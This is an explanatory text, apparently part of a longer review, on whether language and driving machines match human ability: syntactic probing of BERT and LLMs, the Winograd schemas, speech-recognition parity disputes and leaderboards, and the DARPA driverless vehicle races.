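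Individual sentences often departed from this order. In a baseball report that read "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled Toronto a city. In later layers, after the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the team. A pipeline that only passes results forward could not have made this correction.

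Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole dependency trees. They measured the distance between two words in a tree by counting the links on the path between them. In the chef sentence, "chef" and "was" are one link apart, while "store" and "was" are four apart, even though they stand side by side. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, h. The probe searches for a single linear transformation, B, that makes the following approximately true for every pair of words i and j, across many sentences:

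tree distance(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The right-hand side is the squared distance between the two words after the transformation. If the match is good, joining the nearest words reconstructs the tree. Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for BERT and an earlier network, ELMo, but not for simpler baselines. According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, the share of links recovered, ignoring their direction, was 79.8% for the smaller BERT and 82.5% for the larger one.

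These results show that a fairly simple calculation can extract much of a sentence's grammar from a network that nobody trained to parse, but BERT may not perform this calculation itself, and its predictions may not depend on the tree. Tenney and colleagues gave the same caveat about their own probes.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe is itself a trained system, so it can exploit clues that merely correlate with grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that structural probes tend to link nearby words and to represent deeply nested structure poorly. The probes still recover grammatical links much more accurately than the baselines.

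*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared how well three probes found syntactic structure in 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters with how well those models judged grammar. The grammar test used pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability to. Across the whole test, none of the probes' scores significantly predicted the models' accuracy, as one might expect them to if the models' grammar depended on the structure that probes find. Even in some of the hardest cases, where the probe had to find a particular link that seemed necessary for the right answer, its success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time.

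The models may still encode grammar in a form that these probes miss. A more direct test is to interfere with the supposed grammatical information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) trained a classifier to read word classes from BERT's final layer, then removed the direction in the data that the classifier relied on. They repeated this until no such classifier did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common class, then had BERT identify words from what was left.

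When the original words were visible in the input, removing information about word classes lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT seems to use word classes. A probe could find where phrases began with 85% accuracy, but removing that information from the final layer did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT might still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since removing them from the middle layers lowered its accuracy somewhat when the target words were hidden.

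The evidence on dependency labels is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Removing the labels meant deleting 738 directions, which cut accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12.3%. With the target words hidden, both kinds of deletion left accuracy at 4.7%. Deleting so many directions did so much damage that the results are little evidence about dependencies in particular.

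Later work improved the method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions did more damage than the original targeted ones in two of three cases, but that two newer removal methods passed the same comparison with random deletions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that removal can still leave traces of the target information or damage other information.

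In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that networks represent a sentence by combining each word with its role, such as subject or object, and then adding the results. If a network only added up a list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. The researchers fitted a formula that combines words with roles to the internal representations of seven LLMs, then replaced those representations with the formula's output. The models' behaviour hardly changed.

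The formula also allowed precise edits. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", using it to move "clever" from the subject to the object made the model behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is much better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the structure, because changing the structure changed the behaviour in the predicted way. It does not imply that LLMs run the classical pipeline, since they could represent who did what to whom without producing a complete parse or going through the steps in a fixed order.

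### The bitter lesson and the linguists

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that the history of AI favours general methods that make use of computation. Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, so they improve their systems by building in what people know, which helps in the short term. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in the long term the methods that can use more of it win by a large margin. Sutton warned against building in "how we think we think", which is a fair description of how the pipeline was designed.

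The history of parsing partly supports this. Parsers without a hand-designed grammar overtook Collins's, and CamelParser2.0 lost to Gemini because of its built-in single-root rule. But these systems still used human knowledge. The best parsers learned from treebanks, and in the 2026 coreference contest every neural network trained on linguists' annotations beat the LLM that relied only on prompting.

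McCoy and colleagues, researchers in linguistics and cognitive science, offer a different reply. They grant that the success of neural networks makes symbolic structure look unnecessary, but argue that it must be important if networks learn it without anyone building it in. Linguists may therefore have been right that a system needs to represent this structure, even if engineers were wrong to think they had to program it.

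This is compatible with Sutton's argument, because Sutton addresses how to build a successful system, while McCoy and colleagues address what such a system contains. The two positions would conflict only if linguists claimed that hand-built structure will keep beating learned structure, or if Sutton's followers concluded that language has no structure worth studying. Linguistic theory also remains useful for examining LLMs, since McCoy and colleagues needed the concepts of subject and object to know what to edit.

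### The Winograd schemas

Deciding what a pronoun refers to is a small part of coreference, but one version of the task seemed to test understanding. It goes back to Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, which included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to need some knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit.

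Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test made of sentence pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. The two sentences in a pair could differ by only a word or two, and the change had to reverse which noun a pronoun referred to. Both sentences had to be easy for people to understand but impossible to solve by simple word associations alone. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase.

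Each test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule, such as picking the nearest noun, would be right half the time on average. Levesque and his colleagues rejected sentences like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also rejected a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

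With these shortcuts closed off, solving the schemas seemed to require common sense. The trophy example appeared to depend on knowing how size affects whether one thing fits inside another. Other schemas involved gratitude, or what people can see from behind a pillar. Levesque thought the test would be harder to game and much easier to score than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

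Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas and also used component scores in a forecast. Some researchers had doubts about the schemas from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without addressing understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the problem with the right resources.

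At first the test looked very hard. The only official contest, in 2016, began with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems taken from ordinary texts. Six systems entered, most of them based on hand-coded knowledge, and the best scored 58%. Kocijan and colleagues give these later results on the standard set of 273 schema sentences:

| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules that search for relevant background knowledge | 57.1% |
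| 2018 | Custom-built language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% on about half of these sentences in one study and 86.5% on the full set in another, so machines had roughly matched human performance within four years of the contest. Vid Kocijan, who led the work behind the May 2019 result, was then a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted.

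Some of the items were easier than their writers had intended. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. Word association favors the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. In 2021, researchers also attributed inflated scores to lenient scoring and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these problems, existing models scored significantly lower. But they studied models trained on the task, so their findings do not directly explain GPT-3's result.

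WinoGrande, a larger replacement published in 2020, contained about 44,000 sentences written by crowd workers. A filtering program removed many of those that a language model could solve from superficial patterns, but a system soon did well on this test too, reaching 91%. Many of the remaining sentences were not proper schemas, and the wording of one nearly gave away the answer: the waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tablecloths were square".

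Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who both helped create the challenge, concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine would need common sense for this task just because people seem to use it. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it. The researchers also wrote that common sense in general remained unsolved, but they were describing the models of 2022, so their conclusion does not settle what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

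Machines gained broad language ability without anyone first perfecting the components. The programs that tackled the schemas with components, extracting the relevant facts and then reasoning about them, usually failed at the extraction. The language models that beat them needed no separate parser or hand-written store of knowledge. By 2018 parsers scored above 95 on newspaper text, but machines were still not close to human performance on a pronoun test that most people find easy. GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject, though it scored only about 73 when prompted to parse.

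## Can machines transcribe speech as well as people?

Pierce thought that fully general speech recognition would require a native speaker's intelligence. In October 2016, a Microsoft team reported that its system transcribed telephone conversations slightly more accurately than professional transcribers. The result depended on which transcribers the team measured, how carefully those transcribers worked and what the scoring program counted as a mistake.

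### Word error rate

The usual score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript made by people, then counts the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), an essay first published in the New York Times in November 2018, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described how a phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". A scoring program can count "headed" as a substitution for "bareheaded" and "bear" as an insertion, which makes two errors in six words, or an error rate of 33%. Because inserted words count as errors, a bad enough transcript can have an error rate over 100%.

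Mitchell used the mistake as evidence that such programs do not understand what they process. But the mistake is fairly harmless, since the transcript sounds right when read aloud and most readers would guess what the speaker meant. If a doctor says "Do not give her the penicillin", a recogniser that drops "not" could cause the patient's death. Yet its WER would be 17% (one error in six words), the same as if it had dropped "the" and half the WER for the bear mistake.

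### From 70% to 6% on the telephone

The best-known test of conversational speech uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which American strangers discuss an assigned topic. In 2000, NIST built a test from 20 Switchboard conversations and 20 from CallHome, a collection of more casual calls between friends and relatives. Each half has a little over 20,000 words.

Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes papers that show how much transcription error had fallen. Early systems got about 70% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls. By 1995 the figure was about 50%, and early in 2016 a neural network trained on 262 hours of calls reached 11.8%. Microsoft reported 5.8% that October. From 1995, the error rate fell by an average of about 10% a year, twice as fast as the error rate for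 parsers, although the test recordings changed over that period.

Few people in the field had expected neural networks to be responsible. One commenter on the post recalled a 1996 job interview at BBN, a company that did speech research, where the engineers almost laughed him out of the room for proposing them. Microsoft's system combined the results of several neural networks that matched the audio to speech sounds and others that estimated which words were likely to come next.

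### The dispute over human parity

Human parity means a machine score equal to a measured human score on the same test. The dispute was mostly about the human score.

| Source of the figures | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2016, people | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft 2016, machine | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM 2017, people | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM 2017, machine | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft 2017, machine | 5.1% | none announced |

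The first two rows come from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). On Switchboard, the machine's lead of 0.1 points amounts to about 20 words. To get the human figures, Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to the audio that Microsoft already sent to professional transcribers every week. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the mistakes. The aim was to measure professionals "going about their normal everyday business", so the figures do not represent the best that people can do. The transcribers heard the calls in the same short pieces as the machine, with only one speaker's side in each.

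IBM's researchers found these human error rates suspiciously high and measured them again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They used several transcribers and a more elaborate procedure, and took one transcriber's results as the human error rate, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft had reported a human error rate of 11.3% on CallHome. Compared with IBM's transcriber, Microsoft's 2016 system made about 60% more errors on CallHome's conversations between friends and relatives. IBM concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

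IBM also pointed out that Switchboard was unusually easy for machines. Of the 40 speakers in the test, 36 also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Recognisers are good at learning the speech patterns of particular people, so part of their success on Switchboard came from having been trained on the same speakers.

Later in 2017, Microsoft announced that it had matched the 5.1% word error rate that IBM had measured for human transcribers. The new system used the whole history of a conversation to predict the next words, which helped it adapt to the topic. Microsoft reported this result only for Switchboard, so it did not address IBM's point about CallHome. The company also listed remaining challenges, including noisy rooms with distant microphones, accents, and languages with little training data.

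### Careful people and scoring rules

Estimates of human accuracy had been unreliable for years. According to *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019), a widely repeated older figure of a 4% error rate for Switchboard rested on a "personal communication". On a later set of telephone calls, very careful transcribers got 4.1–4.5% of words wrong, and quick ones 9.6%. The same machine can therefore be well behind people or well ahead of them, depending on which group it is compared with.

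Error rates also depend on scoring rules, such as whether "gonna" matches "going to" and whether "don't" counts as one word or two. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) scored human and machine transcripts of CallHome conversations that Microsoft had supplied. Microsoft's earlier analysis of these transcripts had found an error rate of 13.3% for people and 13.6% for the machine. Under Mansfield and colleagues' rules, the rates were 14.0% for people and 12.9% for the machine. They could not reproduce the earlier figures because Microsoft had not fully described how it cleaned the text. Most of their statistical tests found no significant difference between people and the machine, so it is reasonable to describe their average scores as equal.

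People and the machine scored equally but made different kinds of errors. People mostly left words out, while the machine more often wrote the wrong word. On CallHome, it was 80% more likely than people to mistake a content word, such as a noun or a main verb, for another. For example, it wrote "jazz exercise" for "jazzercise", an error similar to Mitchell's bear example. People tended to miss conversational words such as "um" and "uh-huh", and missed over 13% of them on CallHome. The human transcripts were probably more useful for most purposes, since a missing "uh-huh" rarely changes the meaning.

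Mansfield and colleagues conclude instead that a machine that takes part in conversation may have to transcribe the missing words better than people do. Listeners use these hesitations and small signals of attention to take turns and follow corrections, even if they would not write them down.

*Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the later journal version of Microsoft's paper, had a more cautious title but stressed how similar human and machine errors were. It reports that people in its tests found it very hard to tell which faulty transcripts came from humans. A reader may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine produced a single faulty sentence, even if the two make different mistakes over thousands of sentences.

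Mistakes in the reference transcript can also distort scores, because a machine's correct transcription is counted as an error when the reference is wrong. For an audiobook, researchers can compare a transcript with the printed text. Conversation, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, has no objective record other than what human listeners write down. Faria (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, corrected the references and departed from the official scoring method, after which even commercial systems had error rates below 5%. Faria also proposed a measure that does not penalise missing words, and found that it separated people from machines better than WER did. This fits Mansfield and colleagues' finding that people mostly err by omission.

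Microsoft's 2016 claim therefore holds for professionals working at their normal pace on these recordings, but not for IBM's more careful transcribers. Even this narrower result surprised people who had thought that speech recognition required understanding. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum admitted on Language Log to having believed in the 1980s that machines would never transcribe connected speech without first learning to analyse grammar and meaning. The engineers had managed it, Pullum wrote, "without even relying on any syntactic analysis". Pierce had asked for a machine that could type out whatever anyone said, and telephone calls between native speakers of American English are a small part of that.

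### The leaderboard in 2026

The main public comparison of speech recognisers is now the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe its state on 27 March 2026, when it covered 86 systems. The main ranking averages each system's WER on eight sets of short English recordings, including audiobooks, TED talks, business meetings and speeches in the European Parliament. The top system, from Cohere, scored 5.42%. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, an older open model that many developers still build on, scored 7.44%.

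Error rates have since fallen quickly. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Greek company's system averaged a word error rate (WER) of 4.26% but ranked only eleventh on the leaderboard on 11 September 2026. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives a WER of about 1.2% on clean audiobook recordings, the easiest of the eight sets. The leaderboard has no human score, so a low average does not show that machines transcribe speech as well as people.

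Some of the improvement probably comes from fitting models to the tests. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam, Baird and colleagues at Hugging Face and the voice-technology company Hume AI tested 11 open models. In one parliamentary recording, the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six models left it out too. When a generic synthetic voice spoke the same sentence, all 11 included the words.

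The researchers also silenced numbers in audiobook recordings, and some of the highest-scoring models still wrote the missing number in about 30–40% of cases. Several models did this less often on newly collected recordings, so ordinary guessing from context does not fully explain it. On the parliamentary set, the models with the lowest WER were the most likely to repeat errors in the reference transcripts. About 3% of the reference words in that set may be wrong, so even a perfect transcript might have a WER of around 3%.

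In May 2026 the organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard added about 30 hours of recordings that developers cannot download. They still exclude them from the default average, partly because the companies that supplied them also sell training data (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026, and the discussion below it).

### Accents, noise and people talking at once

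Three other recent tests use speech closer to what recognisers process in practice. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) covers accents, emotional speech, background sound and conversation. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people acting out calls between customers and service agents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of African-accented English.

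| Test | Size | Systems | WER | Commercial models left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastav and colleagues (English ranking) | About 170 hours | 86, some commercial | Best average 5.4% | OpenAI's paid services |
| Ayllon and colleagues | About 17 hours | 40, some commercial | Best average 6.7%; 6.5–31.5% on conversation | OpenAI's paid services and Gemini |
| Beck and colleagues | 129 hours, 14 accents | 12, all open-weight | 8.3–16.0% | All |
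| Ashungafac and colleagues | 79 hours, over 100 accents | 19, some commercial | 11.8–63.8% on the main set of read speech | ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, among others, and all models from 2026 |

In Ayllon and colleagues' test, the ten best systems got 4.4–7.0% of words wrong for native English speakers and 6.6–13.0% for speakers from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people use English as a second language.

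Native speakers can be hard to transcribe too. The 12 systems that Beck and colleagues tested had an average WER of 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for general American, 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean. The most accurate system, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, ranged from 4.7% on Australian speech to 11.1% on Scottish. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so some of these differences may come from the individuals and the subjects they discussed. For speakers of African American English, the 12 systems averaged 10.1%, about 40% higher than for general American. In earlier research that Mansfield and colleagues cite, the error rate of several leading recognisers was over 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers, but that research used different systems and recordings.

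The largest gaps appear in the African recordings. Nvidia's Parakeet-tdt-0.6B-v2 had a word error rate of 1.7% on clean audiobooks and 30.2% on read speech in African accents. Intron, the company where Ashungafac and colleagues work, trained its own system on African English and got 11.8%. Intron also produced much of the test data, which may have given its system an advantage, but a gap this large suggests that the other systems were trained on too little speech of this kind.

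Background music causes fewer transcription errors than background noise. The ten best systems in Ayllon and colleagues' test made errors in 2.6–4.0% of words over music, but in 12.5–19.5% over noise such as traffic and crowd chatter. The researchers think chatter is particularly hard to filter out because it is itself speech. These figures come from only about 40 minutes of audio. All ten systems also made more errors with laughter and excitement than with anger or fear.

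Transcription is even less accurate when people talk over one another. In tests by Petrocheilos and colleagues, the word error rate on overlapping speech was 53%. Having three different models vote on each word reduced it to 38%.

Long recordings are also difficult because many recognisers can process only a short stretch of audio at a time. Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 10.7% on the call-centre dialogues when people marked where each stretch of speech began and ended, but 42.9% when a program cut the audio every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of about 8% either way, so newer designs can largely avoid this problem.

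None of these three tests measured human transcribers on the same recordings, so they are limited evidence about parity. Conditions that make speech hard for machines to transcribe also make it hard for people, as the CallHome figures showed. Ayllon and colleagues' answer key may also favour machines, because their annotators corrected transcripts written by a model and may have let plausible errors stand. Beck and colleagues' annotators worked from the audio alone, though nobody measured how often two of them agreed.

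### Speech inside general-purpose models

Older recognisers usually only transcribed speech. Many newer ones combine an encoder, which turns the sound into lists of numbers, with an LLM, which processes those numbers much as it would a written prompt and writes out the words. The LLM can use learned patterns in what people tend to say. Some of these models can also answer questions about a recording or reply in speech.

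At least six of the ten best systems on the leaderboard in March 2026 included an LLM, although Cohere's top-ranked system did not. Most of the six were products built for transcription. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, a more general model that also handles text and images, came ninth with a word error rate of 6.02%. Ayllon and colleagues found that systems with a built-in language model did especially well on spontaneous conversation, perhaps because context helps with false starts and unfinished sentences.

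Adding other abilities does not seem to make transcription worse. When Alibaba's developers extended their Qwen recogniser to identify speakers and understand other sounds, its WER on two audiobook tests changed by no more than 0.05 points, according to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes Audex, a model for both text and audio that outperformed several dedicated recognisers, especially in noise. Live conversation may be more demanding. The model described in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), which listens and talks at the same time, had an average WER of 9.0% on the leaderboard's recordings. Processing audio in chunks of 160 milliseconds instead of 80 reduced this to 8.3%.

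However, general models have no consistent advantage. On African-accented read speech, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a WER of 26.5%, the same as Whisper Large v3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had 24.7%. Intron's specialised system made fewer than half as many errors as any of them. On recordings of Nigerian medical consultations, Gemini had a WER of 27%, while Phi-4 had 130%, which means it made more errors than there were words in the reference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparisons don't include the strongest general models of late 2026.

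A general model can also use information that a transcript leaves out, such as whether "I'm fine" sounds reassuring or angry. In Ayllon and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell which of two recordings expressed a given emotion more strongly 88.5% of the time. Specialised systems did much better than general models at deciding whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The best specialised system had an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 69.0% for the best general model.

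Pierce believed that transcription depends heavily on general intelligence. If so, a more capable language model should make a recogniser much more accurate. Audex's developers found only a modest difference in transcription scores between its 2-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions, and they think the encoder already captures most of the information needed. The larger version uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes the comparison less striking. Still, it suggests that transcribing most of the leaderboard's recordings depends more on recognising the sounds of words than on understanding their meaning.

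## What did the DARPA vehicle races test, and what did winning them foretell?

Between March 2004 and November 2007, DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. In the first, every entry broke down, got stuck or withdrew within eight miles. In the third, six vehicles finished a course through a mock town among other moving cars. The public could not hail a driverless car until 2020, 13 years after the third race, even though veterans of the races led much of the work on developing such cars.

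### From seven miles to 132

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) traces the races to a demand from Congress that a third of US military ground vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Existing research programmes seemed unlikely to deliver that, so DARPA offered prizes. Under the basic rules of the first two races, a vehicle had to cover a desert course in under ten hours, and nobody could steer or correct it once it had started.

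In 2004, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, covering 7.32 miles of the 142-mile course, about 5%, before it ran off a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. Other vehicles ended up on a rock or a steep hill. Tom Strat, DARPA's deputy manager for the contest, said some vehicles followed the satellite coordinates accurately but could not sense obstacles, while others sensed obstacles well but strayed from the route or reacted to things that were not there.

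DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. Of the 23 vehicles that started, all but one got farther than Sandstorm had the year before, and five finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes, at an average of 19 miles an hour. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles finished within about 20 minutes of it, followed by an entry from an insurance company in Louisiana. The fifth finisher, a 15-ton truck, took almost 13 hours and missed the time limit.

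Many of the other 18 dropped out for reasons that had little to do with intelligence, including hardware faults that would not affect a parser's score. A loose wire disabled one vehicle's laser scanner. On another, a steep hill made the oil slosh in the generator, a sensor registered this as a low oil level, and the computers lost power. Princeton's car drove in circles because of a software bug.

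### How Stanley worked

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically complete the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the resulting vehicle, a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders, a camera and satellite antennas on its roof. About 30 programs ran in parallel. They formed a pipeline, like the classical design for understanding language, with data flowing in one direction from the sensors to the steering, throttle and brakes.

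Stanley did not have to find its own route. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 waypoints, with a speed limit and a permitted width for each stretch. A program smoothed the waypoints into a curve, which took about 20 seconds. The car then steered along a path roughly parallel to this curve, shifting left or right where necessary. In simplified form, the steering rule was:

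steering angle = θ + arctan(k × e / v)

Here θ is the angle between the car and its path, e is the distance from the front wheels to the path, v is the speed and k is a constant. The car turns back more sharply the farther it has drifted, but more gently at higher speeds.

The lasers pointed forward and slightly down, each scanning a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved, these lines built up a three-dimensional picture, which the software divided into a grid. If two nearby points in the grid differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres, there was probably an obstacle. But a small error in the car's estimate of its own tilt could produce the same difference. An error of half a degree would misplace a point 30 metres away by 26 centimetres. Using this height rule, the software labelled 12.6% of ground known to be drivable as an obstacle, and some of these false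 obstacles would have forced the car off the road.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the false differences were much larger when more time had passed between the two measurements, because the tilt estimate had had longer to drift. They therefore replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one:

P(|zᵢ − zⱼ| > δ) > α

The software marked an obstacle only if the probability that the heights zᵢ and zⱼ really differed by more than δ exceeded a threshold, α. The estimated uncertainty in the difference grew with the time between the measurements. To tune the settings, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled whatever the car had driven over as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. Many of the side labels were wrong, but they were good enough for tuning and took far less work than the hand annotation that parsers needed. On separate test data, the share of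 drivable ground marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was safe up to 25 miles an hour, but the team thought the vehicle would need to reach 35. To extend this range, the software used the camera. It took a patch of ground that the lasers had shown to be clear and recorded the colours of that patch in the camera image. It then marked connected areas of similar colour as drivable, often as far as 70 metres ahead. The software kept updating the colours as the vehicle drove, so it could adjust from pavement to grass in less than a second.

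Colour is an unreliable guide because drivable ground can change colour, so the camera never influenced the steering. When the camera showed no clear corridor for the next 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on the lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

Stanley also slowed down on rough ground. The shock from a bump grows roughly in proportion to speed, so after a hard jolt the software cut the speed and then raised it again gradually. The team set the size of a tolerable jolt and the rate of recovery by recording how a person drove over mountain tracks. Keeping to the middle of the road was the simplest rule and may have been one of the most useful. Rocks, bushes and fence posts mostly lie beside a desert road, so the car avoided most of them without having to detect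 them.

Stanley became reliable quickly. In December 2004, a person had to intervene about once a mile. By July 2005 it was once every 20 miles, and in the last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying round nobody had to intervene. During the race, however, the stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for up to about a second, which put phantom obstacles on the map. As a result, Stanley swerved sharply four times and once drove briefly onto the bank beside the road. The bank happened to be drivable, but the same swerve on a narrow mountain pass might have ended its race.

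### What Boss added

Stanley could not drive in traffic. It overtook one rival during the race, but only after officials had paused the other car, so Stanley only had to steer around a stationary obstacle. The 2007 race, called the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a closed air force base. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules, park, take turns at junctions and find another route if a road was blocked. Eleven qualified for the final, where they shared the roads with one another and about 50 cars driven by people.

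Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe built by Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and others, won the race. Stanley's sensors faced forward, while those on Boss covered every direction, and two of them could swivel to point down a side road. Its software kept a map of stationary obstacles, a list of moving vehicles with their predicted paths, and an estimate of its own position on the road.

Urmson and colleagues divided planning into three layers. The top layer chose a route by comparing driving times, so it could choose a slower road over a faster one that required a U-turn. The middle layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction. The lowest layer generated possible trajectories for the next few seconds, checked each against obstacles and predicted traffic, and picked the best.

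Boss could distinguish vehicles from other objects only crudely. It classified anything that had moved recently and was in a lane or car park as a vehicle, and nothing else. It would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while its software tried to tell them apart.

Much of the engineering went into getting the car, Boss, unstuck. If Boss could not follow its lane, it tried to reach a series of points farther ahead, then backed up for a different view. Other routines, called "jimmy", "shake" and "bake", dealt with blocked junctions and car parks. As a last resort, if the car had not moved a metre in five minutes, the software picked a nearby point more or less at random and drove there.

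Boss needed these routines. During qualifying, its wheels threw up a cloud of dust. The software recorded the dust as an obstacle and could not erase it, so the car moved back and forth for about a minute. In the final, Boss swerved away from an oncoming robot whose direction it had misjudged, and stopped very close to a concrete barrier. It could not move until its position estimate drifted by about two centimetres, which made the gap appear just wide enough. A software bug also sent it on an unnecessary detour of more than a mile.

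It still finished the 53 miles in 4 hours 10 minutes, 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, three of them without human intervention. Of the rest, two froze at a junction or a traffic circle and two had incidents involving buildings.

### What the rules left out

| Part of everyday driving | 2005 desert race | 2007 town race |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the way | Waypoints supplied for the whole course | A choice of roads on a supplied map |
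| Other traffic | Officials paused slower vehicles | Other robots and about 50 human drivers |
| Pedestrians and traffic lights | None | None |
| Weather | Little variety | Little variety |
| Roadworks and closures | None | A few, staged for the qualifying round |
| Distance | 132 miles, once | 53 miles, once |

DARPA explicitly promised some of these omissions. In 2007, for example, it guaranteed that the parking space a vehicle had to use would be empty. Thrun, who led the Stanford team, wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) that both contests were "far simpler than everyday driving" and did not test how a car copes when a road no longer matches its map. He added that every part of the car would have to become orders of magnitude more reliable.

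The races showed that a single machine could perceive, plan and steer for hours at useful speeds. In the late 1980s, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle had crossed open country at only about walking pace.

### From the races to paid rides

In *A Personal Account of the Development of Stanley* (2006), Thrun called the victory a step towards a technology that "might fundamentally change our lives". He started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson, technology director of the team that built Boss, joined and later ran it. The project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Kyle Vogt, who took part in the 2004 race, co-founded another robotaxi company, Cruise.

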